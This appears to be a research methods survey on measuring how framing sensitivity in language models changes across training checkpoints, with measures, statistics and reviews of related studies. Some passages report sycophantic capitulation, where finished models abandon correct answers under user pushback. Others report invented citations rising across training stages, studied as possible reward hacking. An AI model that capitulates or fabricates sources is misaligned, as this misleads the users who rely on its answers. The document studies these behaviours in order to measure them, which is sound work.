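A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so some disagreement between two wordings is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues measured this on three models and 32 scenarios, generating each response three times. They also rewrote the scenarios in a conversational style to test whether the effect depended on their templates. The recommendation changed in 36.8% of cases with the original templates and 34.2% with the rewritten ones, a difference small enough to be chance. With the conversational prompts, answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% when it was opposite.

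The gap between these two rates has a simple interpretation. Let $p_F(c)$ and $p_U(c)$ be the probabilities that a model gives answer $c$ under the favourable and unfavourable wordings. The chance that two independent answers to opposite wordings disagree is $D_{\text{cross}} = 1-\sum_c p_F(c)\,p_U(c)$. For two answers to the same wording, averaged over both wordings, it is $D_{\text{same}} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c\left[p_F(c)^2+p_U(c)^2\right]$. Subtracting gives

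$$D_{\text{cross}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \big[p_F(c)-p_U(c)\big]^2$$

This is zero only if the wording makes no difference to the probabilities. The shifts are squared, so modest effects look very small. If the unfavourable wording moves 20 percentage points of probability from "uncertain" to "no", disagreement rises by only 4 points. The 27-point gap that Zhang and colleagues found corresponds to a typical shift of about 50 points between two answers.

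Yun and colleagues show why the comparison is necessary. They gave eight models medical questions with the abstracts of relevant clinical trials, then compared the conclusions of the replies. Two replies to the same positively worded question agreed 76.2% of the time, and replies to a positive and a negative version agreed 72.0% of the time. Most of the 28% disagreement between opposite wordings is therefore noise, because replies to the same wording disagreed about 24% of the time. The remaining 4 points may still reflect a typical shift of about 20 points in the chance of reaching a given conclusion, if the negative questions are as noisy as the positive ones.

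In the FRAMEBENCH-HPS follow-up that cut changes of recommendation to 6.7%, both prompts contained the same sentence giving both probabilities, so the remaining changes are about as frequent as repetition alone would produce. The follow-up supplied the missing quantity and removed the difference in vocabulary at the same time, so it cannot show which of them had caused the original effect. A better test of the "at least" objection would supply both quantities and keep the two vocabularies. When Zhang and colleagues kept the two wordings but told the models to identify both probabilities before giving advice, the recommendation still changed in 22.8% of cases, which is some indirect evidence that the objection doesn't fully explain the original effect.

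### FramingQA

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach. Its benchmark, FramingQA, contains 756 contexts from law, finance, medicine and robotics, and turns each written one into dozens of questions. A legal query, for example, might produce "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Some questions name the right category and others a wrong one, with or without a premise that seems to support the named category.

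Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered between 52% and 61% of the yes/no questions correctly. None answered every question correctly for any context. This is expected, because each context has more than 54 yes/no questions, and a model that is right about 57% of the time will almost never get all of them right, whatever the cause of its errors. A "no" to a negated question is also ambiguous, because English speakers use it both to reject a negative statement and to agree with it.

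The multiple-choice results are more informative. Accuracy was 55% to 62% on neutral questions and 70% to 90% when the question named the right option. This shows that the models are open to suggestion, which is different from how they respond to two equivalent statements. A checkpoint study can still use several phrasings of each question, as long as it reports average scores alongside the all-or-nothing score.

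### Which side of a fact the model states

Testing a model's own wording requires a fact that can be stated favourably or unfavourably, such as a hospital record of 1,000 operations with 600 patients alive 30 days later and 400 dead. Each model is asked to summarise the record in one sentence, and a short program can sort the summaries by the figures they contain. A summary with only 60% or 600 is favourable, one with only 40% or 400 is unfavourable, and the rest give both figures or neither. Figures are a better guide than words because an unfavourable summary such as "40% did not survive" still contains the word "survive".

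Researchers should calculate the favourable-frame rate only from replies that state one side, and should also report how many replies state both sides. A training stage that teaches a model to write fuller summaries could leave very few one-sided replies, and the rate would then reflect only an unusual minority.

In the example, the favourable figure is also the larger one, so a model that always reports the larger number would appear to favour good news. Each record therefore needs a mirrored version in which 400 patients are alive and 600 are dead. A model that always reports the larger number will have a favourable-frame rate of 100% on the original and 0% on the mirrored version, for an average of 50%. A model that favours good news will average above 50%. The order of the two outcomes should also vary.

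Published studies of framing in summaries measure something broader. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize news interviews and product reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a summary as changing the framing if its label differed from the source's, which happened in 21.9% of cases on average.

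The judge's errors could account for much of that. When the researchers compared its labels with the star ratings of 500 reviews, the two matched 92% of the time. If the judge mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on reviews are unrelated to its errors on their summaries, about 15% of the pairs will receive different labels even when the summary is faithful. Three of the four models scored between 14.5% and 16% on the reviews. The true share of pairs affected by the judge's errors is probably smaller, since a confusing review is likely to have a confusing summary and star ratings don't always match the text. Still, small differences between models on this measure mean little.

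Sentiment labels also miss the choice between equivalent wordings. In a medical summary, "60% survive" and "40% die" might both count as neutral. One remedy Alessa and colleagues tried was making negative words less probable as the model wrote. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced sentiment changes in the reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, which counts as an improvement on that measure. But the same method could greatly increase a model's favourable-frame rate.

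Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, had a jury of three GPT models label 15,499 news summaries from 27 systems as "Framed" or "Not Framed". A summary counted as framed if it presented the story through a particular interpretation, whether by emphasis, omission or judgemental wording. The label doesn't record which way a summary is framed, so a model that went from always reporting deaths to always reporting survivors could keep the same score. Smaller models had lower framing rates, which Pastorino and Moosavi attribute partly to poor writing, and an early checkpoint could look neutral for the same reason.

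Their method of correcting the jury is worth adopting in any checkpoint study that needs a model to label text. Experts labelled 320 of the summaries and found framing in 77.8% of those the jury had called framed and in 16.3% of those it had not. The researchers used these percentages to adjust the totals. The correction assumes that the jury makes the same errors on every system's writing, so each checkpoint would need its own sample of human labels.

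### Differences in format between checkpoints

For a base model, the item has to look like a document with a blank at the end. Later checkpoints can complete such a document too, so plain text is the only format the whole lineage shares. But users interact with an assistant through its chat format, where it may behave differently. The study should use plain text for any comparison with the base model and run the later checkpoints in both formats. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt would help the base model reply in the right form, but their answers and wording could influence the result. Any examples should be balanced and identical at every checkpoint.

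Some replies will still be unusable, such as when a base model starts another case instead of filling in the blank. The share of valid replies should appear next to every framing score, because a score based on half of the replies is not comparable with one based on nearly all of them. Measuring the probability of each permitted answer directly, as log-odds, avoids discarding replies, but the result may not match what the model would write in a full reply.

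A chat template surrounds the user's message with special markers and may add a default system message. Kim and colleagues used each model's own template, which is sensible for comparing finished models. But if the template changes between neighbouring checkpoints, it can be hard to tell whether a difference in their answers comes from the training or the template. Researchers should save the exact text sent to each checkpoint. If the templates differ, running both checkpoints with both templates will show how much of the difference comes from the format.

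A reasoning trace can also change how a model responds to wording. Elkins and Chun found that apparent support for an action varied across four wordings by an average of 47 percentage points in a version of Grok 4.1 without reasoning, and by 20 points in the reasoning version. The token limit matters too. Kim and colleagues allowed eight tokens for a yes/no answer, which would cut off a trace almost immediately. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL, which displays its reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens and accepted only a complete answer after the trace.

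An explanation written after the answer cannot replace a trace. Elkins and Chun required the decision first, and the explanation supported the opposite decision in 13% of the responses that people checked, and in 32% for the small open-weight models. When the explanation conflicts with the stated decision, a study should score the decision and report the conflict separately.

A person or a model has to classify free-form advice, and model judges handle uncertainty badly. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertain answers and refusals. GPT-5-mini labelled every answer as support or opposition. Judges that label this way would miss nearly every change in FRAMEBENCH-HPS.

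The judge may also share the preferences that the model was trained on. Yun and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it came from a different family than the models they tested. GPT and Qwen models are poor judges for OLMo 3 because both families scored answers during its training. One-word recommendations and numerical summaries avoid the problem because a program can score both.

### One item through OLMo 3 7B Instruct

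The prompt below tests frame sensitivity. It uses a survival rate of 60% because at 90% most checkpoints might recommend the operation under either wording.

```
Decision record
A patient with a serious heart condition is deciding whether to have
an operation. Without it, the condition will slowly get worse.
Outcome data: Of every 100 patients who have the operation, exactly 60
are alive 30 days later.
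Should this patient have the operation?
Recommendation (yes, no or uncertain):
```

The four versions differ only in how the third sentence ends. The unfavourable version ends with "exactly 40 are dead 30 days later". The baseline ends with "exactly 60 are alive and exactly 40 are dead 30 days later", and the fourth version gives the same two figures in the opposite order.

A separate prompt tests the favourable-frame rate:

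```
Hospital record: Of 1,000 patients who had the operation, 600 were
alive 30 days later and 400 were dead.
One-sentence summary for patients:
```

This prompt also has four versions, the original and three that swap the figures, the order of the outcomes, or both. Each checkpoint completes every version 20 times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. With five checkpoints, that makes 400 replies per prompt. The replies are short plain text, so even a 7B model can get through hundreds of items.

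The later checkpoints then receive the same text as a user's message:

| Checkpoint | Plain text | Chat format, direct answer | Chat format, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | No | No |
| Think SFT | Yes | Yes, with an empty trace | Yes |
| Instruct SFT | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Final RL | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request |

Researchers can get a direct answer from the Think SFT checkpoint by inserting the markers that open and close its reasoning trace with nothing between them. They can get reasoning from the later checkpoints by asking them to think through the decision before giving a recommendation. Both methods are slightly artificial, but they help to interpret the step from Think SFT to Instruct SFT, where the training data changes and the model also stops reasoning before it answers. Suppose Think SFT gives the same advice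 under both wordings when it reasons, but Instruct SFT, answering directly, does not. If Think SFT's advice also changes with the wording when its trace is empty, the loss of reasoning is the more likely explanation. If its advice stays the same without a trace, the new training data is more likely to be responsible.

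## Measuring frame drift without mistaking confidence for resistance

For the heart-operation prompts, each checkpoint assigns a probability to each recommendation under each wording. Researchers can use these probabilities to score the framing effect in several reasonable ways, and after a single stage of training one score may rise while another falls. This usually happens because training has also changed the model's confidence in its answers.

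### The measures

For one item at one checkpoint, let $p_F(a)$, $p_U(a)$ and $p_N(a)$ be the probabilities of answer $a$ under the favourable wording, the unfavourable wording and the neutral baseline that states both figures. Under wording $w$, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are

$$L_w = \log\frac{p_w(\text{yes})}{p_w(\text{no})}$$

Four measures follow, each calculated over all $n$ items:

- The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the most probable answer changes with the wording, so that $\arg\max_a p_F(a) \neq \arg\max_a p_U(a)$.
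- The *probability gap* is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[p_{F,i}(\text{yes}) - p_{U,i}(\text{yes})\right]$.
- *Frame push* is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[L_{F,i} - L_{U,i}\right]$.
- *Firmness* is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |L_{N,i}|$, the average lead of the preferred answer on the baseline.

If the model may also answer "uncertain", a study should calculate push separately for "yes" against "uncertain" and for "uncertain" against "no", because nearly all the changes that Zhang and colleagues found were within one of these pairs. Firmness is then the top answer's lead over the runner-up.

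For the model's own statements, let $f = n_{\text{fav}}/(n_{\text{fav}}+n_{\text{unf}})$ be the favourable share of its one-sided summaries of the original records, and $f'$ the same share for the mirrored records. The *favourable-frame rate* is $R = \frac{1}{2}(f+f')$. *Frame drift* is the change in any measure $M$ of frame sensitivity, or in $R$, from one checkpoint to the next:

$$\Delta M = M(\text{after}) - M(\text{before})$$

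### One stage, two opposite results

In an invented example, an SFT checkpoint has log-odds of recommending a treatment of +0.8 under the favourable wording and −0.4 under the unfavourable one. After DPO, the log-odds are +4.0 and +2.0. For simplicity, the model can only answer yes or no, and the baseline lies halfway between the two wordings.

| | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, favourable wording | +0.8 | +4.0 |
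| Log-odds, unfavourable wording | −0.4 | +2.0 |
| Chance of "yes", favourable wording | 69% | 98% |
| Chance of "yes", unfavourable wording | 40% | 88% |
| Does the preferred answer flip? | Yes | No |
| Probability gap | 29 points | 10 points |
| Frame push | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Firmness | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The flip and the probability gap suggest that DPO made the model much less sensitive to wording, while frame push suggests that it made the model more sensitive. The measures disagree because a change in log-odds has little effect on a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. The slope of probability with respect to log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.05 at 95%. After DPO, the model's probability for this treatment is so extreme that even a larger push barely changes it.

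If both checkpoints were undecided about some other treatment and their pushes stayed the same, the wording would move the SFT checkpoint's probability by 29 points and the DPO checkpoint's by 46. A study limited to easy decisions could therefore conclude that DPO had reduced framing effects when it had increased them for the hardest decisions. The flip rate and the probability gap describe the advice users receive on the tested items, so a study should report them alongside push.

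Push has to be calculated from the model's token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can read, because sampling replies is not enough. A checkpoint with a 98% chance of answering "yes" will do so in all of 20 sampled replies about 70% of the time, and the log-odds estimated from those replies would be infinite.

### Sharpening looks like frame drift

Push can also mislead. Suppose that a stage of training multiplies all of a model's log-odds by the same factor $k$. This is called sharpening, and it makes the model more decisive about everything. Frame push grows too:

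$$kL_F - kL_U = k\,(L_F - L_U)$$

With $k = 5/3$, the SFT checkpoint's log-odds become +1.33 and −0.67, and its push becomes 2.0, the same as after DPO. Sampling from the SFT checkpoint at temperature 0.6 would scale the log-odds this way without any training. Adding 2.67 to both then gives +4.0 and +2.0, the DPO checkpoint's log-odds. In this example, DPO could therefore have made the model more decisive and more likely to favour treatment in general, without specifically changing how it responds to framing.

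Sharpening can also raise the favourable-frame rate. If a model chooses the favourable wording 60% of the time and its log-odds triple, it will choose it 77% of the time. But sharpening moves the rate on every record away from 50%, so where the model used to choose the unfavourable wording more often, it should now do so even more. A real shift towards favourable wording would raise the rate on both kinds of record.

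For push, the remedy is to measure how much the model reacts to a change of wording that leaves the frame alone. Each item needs a neutral paraphrase, such as "exactly 60 are living 30 days after surgery" for "exactly 60 are alive 30 days later". The direction of such a difference is arbitrary, so its size is best measured by a root mean square:

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(L_{F,i} - L_{F',i}\right)^2}$$

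where $F'$ is the paraphrase of the favourable wording. The unfavourable wording needs the same treatment. Sharpening multiplies frame push and $P$ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If $P$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example, the ratio would be 4 at both checkpoints, and sharpening would be a sufficient explanation. If $P$ stayed at 0.3, the ratio would rise from 4 to 6.7, which would be evidence that DPO made the model more responsive to framing in particular.

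The paraphrase control can change a conclusion even within a single model. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of framing, all broader than equivalent pairs, on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Retelling a scenario to bring out different values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases. Describing an option more vividly had no clear effect beyond that of paraphrasing. It changed 9% to 17% of decisions, compared with 11% to 19% for paraphrases.

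The paraphrase should change about as much text as the frame does. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models combine two personas they have been told to adopt, compared the effect of changing the instruction's framing with the effect of paraphrasing one framing. It used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Changing the framing moved the answers by 0.24 to 0.34, and paraphrasing moved them by 0.02 to 0.08. But the paraphrases changed only the phrase connecting the two personas, so a fuller rewording might have moved the answers more.

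A stage of training could also make a model less sensitive to paraphrasing, for example by including many phrasings of the same request. $P$ would then fall and the ratio would rise even if the response to framing had not changed. A second yardstick would therefore help, and the spread of the model's log-odds across items is a natural choice because sharpening increases it too.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) used this measure to compare base and instruction-tuned models. It tested how strongly each model preferred a true answer to a false one, and how far that preference shifted when someone endorsed the false answer. In raw log-odds, instruction tuning increased the typical preference for the truth by 10.75 and the shift under pressure by 2.67. But the tuned models' preferences were also spread 3.9 times as widely. Measured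 against each model's own spread, the difference in shift was 0.15 standard deviations in the tuned models' favour, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.49, so there was no clear difference. The tuned models gave up correct answers less often (16.3% against 23.3%) because they started with a stronger preference for the truth.

The spread is also an imperfect measure, because log-odds spread out more widely when a model learns to tell good treatments from bad ones. If frame push rises relative to both paraphrases and spread, sharpening is an unlikely explanation.

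### Thirteen checkpoints under pressure

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest application of these ideas to released checkpoints. It tests 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These include the base, SFT, DPO and final models of OLMo 2, and the SFT, DPO and final models of Tülu 3, which shares its base with Llama 3.1 Instruct. For Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the study includes only a base and a finished model. Only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 can therefore show what happens between SFT and DPO.

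Each test was a multiple-choice question from one of four datasets, shown once by itself and once with a sentence naming an option, such as "I think the answer is B". Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters at the point where the answer begins. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the option that the sentence names, $p_0$ the probabilities without the sentence and $p_s$ the probabilities with it. Then

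$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}_s = \log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

Their "gap" is a lead in log-odds, so $\text{gap}_0$ corresponds to firmness, not to the probability gap above. A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as $\text{gap}_0$. The main analysis used questions that the model had answered correctly by itself and sentences that named a wrong option.

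Post-training increased the top answer's lead over the runner-up by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset, while accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few points. The lead grew at every stage in OLMo 2, but only through SFT and DPO in Tülu 3. The later models changed their answers less often in these tests, but the sentence shifted their preferences between answers no less than it did in earlier models.

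To compare questions of similar firmness, Yao and colleagues sorted each checkpoint's correctly answered questions into five equal groups by $\text{gap}_0$ and plotted each group at its median. Within a checkpoint, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three from the least firm group to the most firm, while the lead grew several-fold. Most of the variation in flip rates therefore came from differences in the lead.

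Still, sorting by firmness does not remove the effect of sharpening. If push is about the same at every level of firmness, multiplying all log-odds by $k$ gives the sharpened model $k$ times the push at any given level. A framing study therefore needs the paraphrase control as well as the firmness groups. The results also show that sharpening can't be assumed. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the differences between the effects of strong and weak suggestions widened several-fold after post-training, roughly as expected from sharpening. In the Llama 3.1 lineage, including Tülu 3, the leads grew but the pushes stayed within the base model's range, so those models became less responsive relative to their firmness.

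#### Deference in the prompt and capitulation in conversation

The study's main finding is that two behaviours, both usually called sycophancy, appear at different points in training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to some sources than to others. For instance, a professor's statement shifted the model's answer more than one from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons and tested them across five lineages and four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the comparison went the same way in the base model and the finished one.

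Part of this effect comes from repetition. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" mentions B without endorsing it, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the professor's statement added only about one unit of log-odds more than this sentence did.

Capitulation in conversation followed a different pattern. When the model had answered correctly and the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. They gave up no more than 20% in any group, apart from the two least firm groups for Qwen2.5. The finished models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after SFT, then fell after DPO, whereas in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage from SFT onwards. The preference stage had opposite effects in these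 two lineages, so neither supports a general rule about it.

When the reply named a wrong option, post-trained models adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model, so firmness in one setting is evidently a poor guide to firmness in another.

The evidence that capitulation begins after the base model comes from only three base models. OLMo 2's base model was excluded because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. One dataset, whose questions had only two options, was an exception to the pattern. The chat format probably doesn't explain the difference between base and finished models, since Yao and colleagues ran the base models in the chat templates of their finished versions. But the template does affect firmness. Mistral Instruct's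 lead was 5 to 8 in plain text and 14 to 16 in chat, so a framing study should measure firmness in the same format as push.

Like other sycophancy tests, these do not measure how a model responds to equivalent pairs, but the difference between the two settings suggests an extra framing test. After the model gives advice based on the survival rate, the user could reply with the equivalent death rate. In a control conversation, the user would repeat the survival rate instead. If the advice changes more often after the death rate, the frame has an effect beyond that of the reply itself.

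### Paired comparisons

Every checkpoint should see the same items, because some scenarios produce a large push in almost any model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the resulting gain in precision as "free". Let $d_i$ be the change in push on scenario $i$ between two checkpoints and $\bar d$ its average over $n$ scenarios. The standard error of the drift is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i-\bar d\right)^2}$$

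Suppose push has a standard deviation of 1.5 across 240 scenarios at both checkpoints, and the two sets of pushes have a correlation of 0.8. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give a 95% interval of ±0.27 around the drift, while a paired analysis would give ±0.12. A high correlation is likely because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training.

The unit of analysis should be the scenario rather than the individual prompt. FRAMEBENCH-HPS uses each of its 240 scenarios at four probabilities of success, which gives 960 pairs. The four versions of a scenario describe the same operation, so their results are not independent. If those results have a correlation of 0.5, the 960 pairs carry about as much information as 384 independent ones. The ratio of observations to questions can be much higher. De Marez and colleagues compared base and tuned models using 28,704 paired observations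 from only 87 questions.

A bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole scenarios, as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does for grouped items and repeated answers. Each repetition draws 240 scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all of each scenario's wordings, probabilities and checkpoints, and recalculates the drift. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same draws can provide intervals for the flip rate, favourable-frame drift and the ratio of frame push to paraphrase push.

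With more than two checkpoints, a mixed-effects model can estimate all the stages together while allowing each scenario its own typical level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this model generalizes the usual formulas for paired and clustered data. Confidence intervals from either the model or the formulas describe how the result might differ with other scenarios, but not how it might differ if a training stage such as DPO were run again.

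OLMo 3 7B Instruct has five checkpoints, so there are four stage contrasts. Testing each contrast for drift in both push and favourable-frame rate takes eight tests, which makes a false positive quite likely at the 5% level. Holm's correction orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/8, the second with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The correction also increases the number of scenarios required. In the example above, an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.2 takes about 177 scenarios for a single test, but about 288 at Holm's strictest threshold.

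### A registered study of training stages

An analyst could use the numbers from the worked example to defensibly report either that DPO reduced framing or that it increased framing. Pre-registration prevents this by committing researchers to a measure before they see any results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how this works in a study of released checkpoints. The behaviour is again different from framing, but the same design applies to framing.

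The study tested four stages each of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Naboulsi fixed 900 questions before querying any model and published a hash of the file so others could check that it had not changed. A third of the questions asked for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for sources that do not exist. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 replies. Naboulsi also recorded the exact revision of every model, because a model's name on Hugging Face, where these models are published, can point to new files after an update. Those files include the chat template as well as the weights.

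The registered prediction was that invented citations would increase fastest on obscure questions, where bluffing would be most useful. The results did not confirm this. The odds of a reply containing an invented citation rose by a factor of 2.41 per stage overall, but the extra increase on obscure questions was small and uncertain (a factor of 1.09, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.21). On obscure questions, the estimated share of replies with an invented citation rose from 5% in the base models to 57% in the final ones. Without the registration, this large general rise could easily have been presented as confirmation.

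A separate analysis of each stage showed that most of the rise happened at SFT. Compared with the base model, the odds were 10 times as high after SFT, and 17 times as high after DPO and after the final stage. A single "per stage" figure hides this, so a framing study should estimate each stage contrast separately. The low starting point is also partly an artefact, because a reply without citations cannot contain an invented one. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's replies contained any citation, against 76% of the final model's. This is another reason to report the share of valid replies at every checkpoint.

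Despite registering the study, Naboulsi ran only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints, and noticed after the main analysis that this had reduced the chance of detecting the predicted effect from 97.5% to 73%. Adding three checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the extra increase on obscure questions still did not appear (a factor of 0.93). The paper lists 14 amendments to the plan, with the evidence available when Naboulsi made each one.

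One of these amendments is relevant to choosing a measure of drift. It concerned the difference between asking for citations and asking for a longer answer. The plan treated differences under 5 percentage points as unresolved, but on pilot data one reasonable formula gave −2 points and another gave −7, so the verdict depended on the formula. The first draft of the amendment also interpreted every possible result as compatible with the hypothesis. After reviewers objected, the final version specified a result that would count against the hypothesis. The plan for a framing study could similarly rule out claiming frame drift unless push rises relative to neutral paraphrases.

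The scoring can drift too. Naboulsi used a language model with web access to check the citations that an automatic search had not confirmed. The model classified 37% of the first 16,500 citations as invented and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of questions and models was almost the same. Each period also contained a similar mix of checkpoints, so the change did not distort the comparison between stages, and a statistical test found no sign that it had. If Naboulsi had scored the checkpoints one after another, the drift in scoring could have been mistaken for an effect of training. A study that uses a model to classify advice should therefore shuffle the replies from all checkpoints before scoring them, and score a sample again at the end.

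## Evidence from base models and supervised fine-tuning

No published study appears to have run equivalent pairs over the SFT, preference and RL checkpoints of a released model. The closest studies score framing in models that have only had SFT, follow whole lineages but measure sycophancy, or compare a base model with its finished assistant and skip the checkpoints between. These results give some evidence about how much frame sensitivity could already be in place before preference training starts, but they can't show where it begins.

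### Framing after a swap of instruction data

SFT first came under suspicion because *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak et al., 2024) found that instruction-tuned models often showed stronger cognitive biases than the base models they came from. This result left open whether the instruction data had taught the biases or brought out something the base models had already learned.

To separate these explanations, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two models: OLMo-7B, from the first generation of Ai2's OLMo family, whose SFT used the conversations in Tülu 2, and T5-11B, an older model whose SFT used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 new models. If the instruction data determine the biases, models trained on the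 same data should have similar biases, whatever their base model.

Itzhak and colleagues scored each model on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one that contains the biasing element. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the bias is in the direction seen in people. Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether the models formed tighter clusters when grouped by base model or by instruction data. Their main measure, the silhouette score, also runs from −1 to 1, and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other. It was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data and 0.014 when grouped at random.

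The base model therefore mattered more, although 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlapped a good deal. When the researchers clustered the models on individual scenarios instead of whole biases, both groupings beat chance (0.066 for base models and 0.034 for data), so the instruction data also had an effect. They found the same order in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. That replication adds little, because six models can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten.

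The framing scores show the pattern more clearly than the overall clustering does:

| Base model | Instruction data | Framing score for each seed | Mean | Original SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tülu 2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 | |
| T5-11B | Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| T5-11B | Tülu 2 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 | |

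On average, the OLMo models scored 0.38 higher than the T5 models, while training on Tülu 2 instead of Flan raised the score by only 0.04. The 95% intervals, estimated from the spread between seeds, are 0.18 to 0.57 for the base model effect and −0.15 to 0.24 for the data effect.

But the scores in the last column don't fit this pattern. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.44, four times the average of the new models with the same base and the same kind of data, and higher than the original OLMo SFT model. The new runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and only about 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Itzhak and colleagues had checked that the new models recovered at least 85% of the originals' gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a model can evidently pass that check without reproducing the original's response to framing. The swap is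 good evidence that fine-tuning on a modest amount of instruction data leaves the base model's response to framing roughly unchanged, but a full SFT stage may change it much more.

The study gives no framing scores for the base models, so it is also unclear whether they were sensitive to framing. It does give base-model scores for some other biases, including the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both base models scored close to zero on this bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), but after their original SFT they scored −0.32 and 0.50. In the swap, the average stayed negative for OLMo and positive for T5, whichever dataset was used. So even when a base model scores near zero on a bias, it may still determine whether SFT raises or lowers that score, and the same SFT data may raise frame sensitivity in one lineage and lower it in another.

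The design limits conclusions about framing in two ways. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, so an effect attributed to "pretraining" could come from any difference between the base models. Itzhak and colleagues illustrate framing with a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, but their scores come from management scenarios whose wording the paper does not print, so the two versions of a scenario may not be equivalent.

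### Base models against finished assistants

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did score base models, and their test is closer to an equivalent pair than its name suggests. It has 60 scenarios without stated probabilities, such as a student who has reviewed most of the material for an exam. In one prompt the model estimates the chance that the student will pass, and in another the chance that the student will not. With $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the two estimates in percent, the measure is

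$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-) = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism, but the formula doesn't justify the name, because swapping the estimates for success and failure gives the same result. Estimates of 70% for success and 45% for failure give a skew of +15, and so do estimates of 45% for success and 70% for failure. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognize this when they note that GPT-5.4-mini's positive skew comes from high estimates of both outcomes.

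Skew does, however, measure a framing effect. The chance of success is $s^+$ when the question asks about success and $100 - s^-$ when it asks about failure, so skew is the difference that the question's wording makes. A positive value means that the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, and a negative value means that it gives too little. Read this way, the results for 11 base models and their chat versions are the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of frame sensitivity:

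| Model | Base | Chat | Size of the wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | Smaller |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | Larger |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | Larger |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | Smaller |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | Smaller |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | Smaller |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | Larger |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | Larger |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | Larger |
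| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | Larger |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | Smaller |

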